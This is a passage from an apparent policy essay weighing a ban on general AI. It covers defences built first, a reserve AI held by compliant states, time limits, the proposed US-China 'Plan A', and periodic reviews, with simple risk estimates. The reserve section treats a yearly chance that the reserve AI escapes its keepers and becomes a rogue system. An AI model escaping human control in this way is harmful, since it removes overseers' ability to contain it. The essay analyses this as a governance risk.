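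Building defences first applies an older idea called differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means speeding up technologies that improve safety and holding back dangerous ones (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Masks, filters and verified software fit this idea well.

These defences would also help in a world without a ban. If they lowered *m* from 0.9 to 0.7 and *n* from 0.3 to 0.2, the risk with a 1% leak would be 0.13 under the ban and 0.10 without it. Both risks would be lower than before, but the ban would compare less favourably. Governments should therefore build these defences whatever they decide about general AI, and should not count all the benefit in the ban's favour.

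**A reserve system** gives compliant states a general AI of their own, so that the first defector would face an equal, but the reserve could itself become a rogue system. In the table, a 1% yearly chance of escape cancels out the reserve's benefit, even though the reserve cuts the failure rate from 90% to 50%. The true result would probably be worse, because an escape would also leave the defenders without the system they had planned to use against a rogue. With an escape chance of 0.2% a year, the risk would fall to about 0.11. A reserve is worth considering only if its keepers can guard it much better than the rest of the world guards the ban, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

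**A time limit** helps only by ending the ban before leaks become common. In the earlier example of a growing leak, the risk over the first ten years is about 0.07. Without a ban, the risk over the same period would be about 0.09 if rogue systems were equally likely to appear in each year. A ten-year ban would therefore be slightly better than none, but a twenty-year ban would be clearly worse than none. But the ban only postpones the danger unless states use the time to strengthen defences or make general AI safer.

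Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, relies on this kind of limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A assumes that a project with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the two countries should finish their work before then. A narrow-only regime might have less time, because its members would not be improving general systems. Plan A would also protect against a sudden collapse by letting each side destroy the other's new computing power, through kill switches or by placing data centres in third countries. The same measures would suit a narrow-only regime because they reduce the overhang that a collapse would release.

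A short limit also makes cheating less attractive. In Gan's model, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up cannot overtake the leader during a pause of less than 12 months, even if its cheating goes undetected. A longer ban has to rely on inspections. But a fixed end date gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare to race as soon as it passes.

Governments may also ignore the date. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that temporary bans sometimes become permanent, as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests did. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers this risk low because people would not forget such a promising technology. She also thinks that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. Her argument is persuasive for a ban that works, but a permanent ban that let more violations through every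 year could be worse than either alternative.

It might be better to review the ban every few years, when states could renew it, tighten its limits on computing power, or allow a particular system after safety tests. Carlsmith prefers something like this to a single pause, although he warns that rivals may refuse to show each other the designs that such tests require. Regular reviews would at least give states a chance to notice that leaks were becoming more likely, and time to relax the rules gradually.
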